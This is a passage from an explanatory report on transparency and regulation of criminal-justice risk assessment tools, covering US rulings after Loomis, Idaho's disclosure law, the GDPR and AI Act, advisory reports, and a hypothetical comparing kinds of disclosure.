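The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, Duke Today reported. The refusal was not a ruling on the merits, so the Wisconsin decision binds only that state's courts.

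### Later American rulings and laws

At the time of Loomis, state laws focused more on getting judges to use risk tools than on opening the tools to inspection. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider a defendant's risk assessment and that Washington required it where an assessment was available. Ohio's prison department had to select a single validated tool. Validation means testing a tool's predictions against what people later did, which can be done without showing the defence the formula.

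Later rulings mostly settled narrower questions. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a man on probation was entitled to see his full LSI-R assessment, because he could not challenge answers he had not read. The Iowa Supreme Court left the constitutional question open in 2018 because the defendants had not raised it at sentencing. New York prisoners serving life terms for crimes they committed as juveniles filed the lawsuit *Flores v. Stanford*. In 2021, the federal court ordered Northpointe to give material behind COMPAS to the prisoners' expert, who had to keep it confidential.

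Idaho's legislature went much further in 2019 with a law on tools that estimate risk for bail decisions. It has three main requirements:

1. The public can inspect, audit and test the records and data that the developers used to build and validate the tool.
2. A party to a criminal case can review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's own score.
3. Nobody who builds or uses the tool can claim a trade secret to block the disclosure of those records in court.

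The second requirement would have given Loomis what he asked for, but the law covers bail and he was challenging a sentence. The same year, California passed a law requiring pretrial agencies to publish each item in their tool with its scoring and weight, and to validate the tool at least every three years. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review its risk assessment system for federal prisons every year and to publish it, so anyone can look up the points in PATTERN.

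Prisoners seeking parole probably depend more on such laws than defendants do. The Wisconsin Supreme Court observed that the due-process protections at sentencing may not apply to many routine corrections decisions. A prisoner like Glenn Rodríguez, who could not find out how a wrong answer had affected his COMPAS score, may therefore have a weaker constitutional claim than Loomis had.

### Trade secrets and gaming

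Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret because a rival could copy published weights for free. If every developer faced that risk, companies might invest less in new tools. This is a reasonable argument for some protection, but a court can issue a protective order that lets the defence's expert study the formula and forbids the expert to share it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered this kind of access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence.

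Under a protective order, the defendant still needs an expert, and criminologists and other defendants cannot learn from the expert's findings. The *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024), from the Computing Community Consortium, a group of American computer scientists, recommends instead that systems with proprietary workings, inputs, weights or data sources play no role in pretrial detention, sentencing, parole or prison classification. An agency that followed this stricter advice would not necessarily lose accuracy, because a regression with two inputs matched COMPAS and the PSA's points are already public.

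Defenders of secrecy also worry that defendants who know the weights will game the tool. The risk depends on the inputs. Defendants cannot remove a conviction from a court database, but they can lie about drug use or friends. Secrecy does little to prevent such lies, because defendants can usually guess the safe answers without seeing the weights. If Northpointe's guide is right that COMPAS depends largely on criminal history, defendants have little opportunity to game it. Some changes in behaviour would even be welcome, such as a prisoner finishing school to lower their risk score.

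Keeping a tool's weights secret does not stop staff from gaming it either, since the Catalan professionals who admitted adjusting answers had no published table of weights.

### European rights to an explanation

According to Duke Today in 2017, European law would soon require companies to explain how their algorithms reach decisions about people. The law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

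The GDPR protects prisoners less than it seems to, because it does not cover police and prison authorities when they process data to investigate crimes or carry out sentences. A separate 2016 directive covers that work. Like the GDPR, it restricts decisions made by computer alone, but it lets national law authorise them with safeguards that include human intervention. In any case, most risk tools only advise a person, who then decides.

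The EU's Court of Justice made the second point less of an obstacle in December 2023, when it held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Spanish police rarely change the risk level that VioGén computes, so a lawyer might argue that computing the level is also an automated decision. But the ruling interprets the GDPR, so a court would have to extend it to the directive.

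*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer had a right to learn which personal data the credit agency had used and how, in a form the customer could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which shows how different personal data would have changed the result, might be. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

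The customer's right came from Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The directive for police and prisons has no matching clause, so a Catalan prisoner could not simply demand the same explanation of a RisCanvi score.

### The AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 partly fills this gap. As Singh and Castillo point out, it classifies recidivism risk assessment as a high-risk use, so developers must show that a tool is appropriately accurate and robust, and must guard against bias that feeds back into later data. They must also design the tool so that the agency can interpret its output and a trained person can disregard or override it. These duties don't require a simple model, so a developer could try to meet the interpretability requirement with a black box and a post-hoc explanation. Regulators would have to decide whether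 that was sufficient.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask for a clear explanation when an agency bases a significant adverse decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it may not have to cover how the system calculated its output. An agency might answer that the score was high and that the board gave it some weight, and the prisoner would learn little more than Loomis did.

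The Act also bans the use of AI systems to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime. Tools that use recorded convictions and leave the decision to staff would more likely be classed as high-risk, though courts will need to clarify the boundary.

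The ban has applied since February 2025. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and justice. Whether a new tool must meet those duties in December 2026 therefore depends on the final terms of the delay. Under the original text, public authorities had until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line, unless they significantly changed the design first. Replacing RisCanvi's regression with a new model could therefore make the duties apply sooner.

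A hand-made point table may fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A table that a program such as SLIM derived from data would probably count as AI, even if the two tables looked the same.

### What American and Canadian advisers recommend

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) sets out steps for American agencies considering buying a tool. A task force under Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas, wrote it. Agencies first ask whether the system impairs a person's right to contest a decision. If it does, they have to fix the problem or treat the system as prohibited. A tool with secret weights would arguably fail this test until its maker disclosed them.

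The task force does not exclude models that are merely complicated. It advises agencies to examine black boxes more closely and perhaps put them in a higher risk class. For such systems it recommends testing by experts independent of the vendor, contracts with audit and termination rights, and a formal review at least yearly. *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) introduces the worked examples that the task force added in September 2026. One covers AI tools for classification in state prisons, the kind of decision Michigan's new system is meant to inform.

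All of this is voluntary and requires staff that many agencies do not have. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* predicts that most agencies will be unable to assemble the mixed teams of experts that a proper evaluation needs. It notes that vendors market directly to practitioners, most of whom lack the time and expertise to test the products. It also examines how governments could turn the task force's advice into lasting rules.

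Canada's main proposals come from the Law Commission of Ontario. It published 29 recommendations in October 2026 after hearing from more than 1,400 people, according to CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). The commission's *Project Overview* lists new legislation, risk categories for AI systems, a public registry and a dedicated supervisory body. Agencies would also have to disclose their use of AI, assess its impact and audit it continuously (So, 2026, *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice*). The commission also wants more legal aid funding so that defence lawyers can respond to AI evidence, and a legal aid centre to train them and support test cases.

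These proposals cover tools ranging from facial recognition to court software, so they contain less detail about risk scores than a bail lawyer might want. The commission examined risk scores separately in *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism* (2025). The commission's plan for new rules on AI evidence would help most at trial. In Wisconsin, the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, which is why the court in Loomis never considered whether COMPAS would meet the standard for scientific testimony. New Canadian rules would need to cover bail and sentencing hearings explicitly to avoid a similar gap.

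According to the commission's report, no Canadian government has passed a law on the use of AI by police or criminal courts. But in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the federal prison service had broken its legal duty to keep accurate information by using risk tools on Indigenous prisoners without checking that the tools were valid for them.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, similarly describes the UK's rules as patchy and confused. The committee heard evidence that prisoner profiling disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. People can ask for a score's formula only if they know the score exists, and the committee warned that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them.

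### One defendant and four kinds of disclosure

A hypothetical defendant shows how much the type of disclosure matters. He is 29, was charged two years ago, and has four prior misdemeanor charges on file, one of which belongs to another man with the same name. The file also wrongly lists him as unemployed. One court uses the three-row Broward table described earlier, which gives him 3 points and a 73% risk of a new charge. Another court uses a random forest on the same file.

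| What his lawyer receives | Find the wrong charge | Work out the corrected risk | Challenge the weight of his age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Yes | No | No |
| Source code and trained forest | Only if the inputs come too | Yes, with an expert | Partly, with an expert |
| Post-hoc explanation of the forest | Perhaps, if it lists the charges | Only if it covers this exact change | Only if it is faithful to the forest |
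| Point table and inputs | Yes | Yes, by hand | Yes |

A lawyer who is given only the inputs finds both errors but cannot tell which one affects the score. She might spend the hearing proving that her client has a job, although the table ignores employment. If she also has the table, she sees that removing the other man's charge leaves 2 points and a 50% risk, and that one of those points is only for being 31 or younger. If she persuades the judge not to hold her client's age against him, the relevant risk is 27%.

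The forest's source code is more useful than critics sometimes allow, provided that the lawyer also gets the trained model, which contains the questions the forest learned from the data. With both, an expert can enter the corrected record and get the new score without understanding the trees. The expert could also change the man's age and see how his score changes, but this would not explain why age has that effect, and a defendant on legal aid may not be able to pay for the expert's work.

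A post-hoc explanation costs the lawyer nothing and might be enough. If it showed that one fewer charge would lower the risk to 50%, she could use it as she uses the table. But the software selects which changes to report, she cannot check them, and a different method might give other reasons for the same score.

Idaho's law would make the secret table public and solve the lawyer's problem. Applied to HART, it would not have helped a custody officer explain a forecast. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court recognised that a formula can be too complex to serve as an explanation, but it required a better explanation, not a simpler model. A rule that limited risk tools to ten rows would exclude HART, but it would not have helped Loomis, whose score may have come from a short formula that the company refused to disclose.

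Courts can order a company to reveal a formula years after an agency bought it, as the New York prisoners' case shows. Disclosure cannot make a random forest readable, however, so an agency has to address complexity before it signs the contract. The contract can also address secrecy by requiring the vendor to give every defendant's lawyer the inputs and the full scoring rule.
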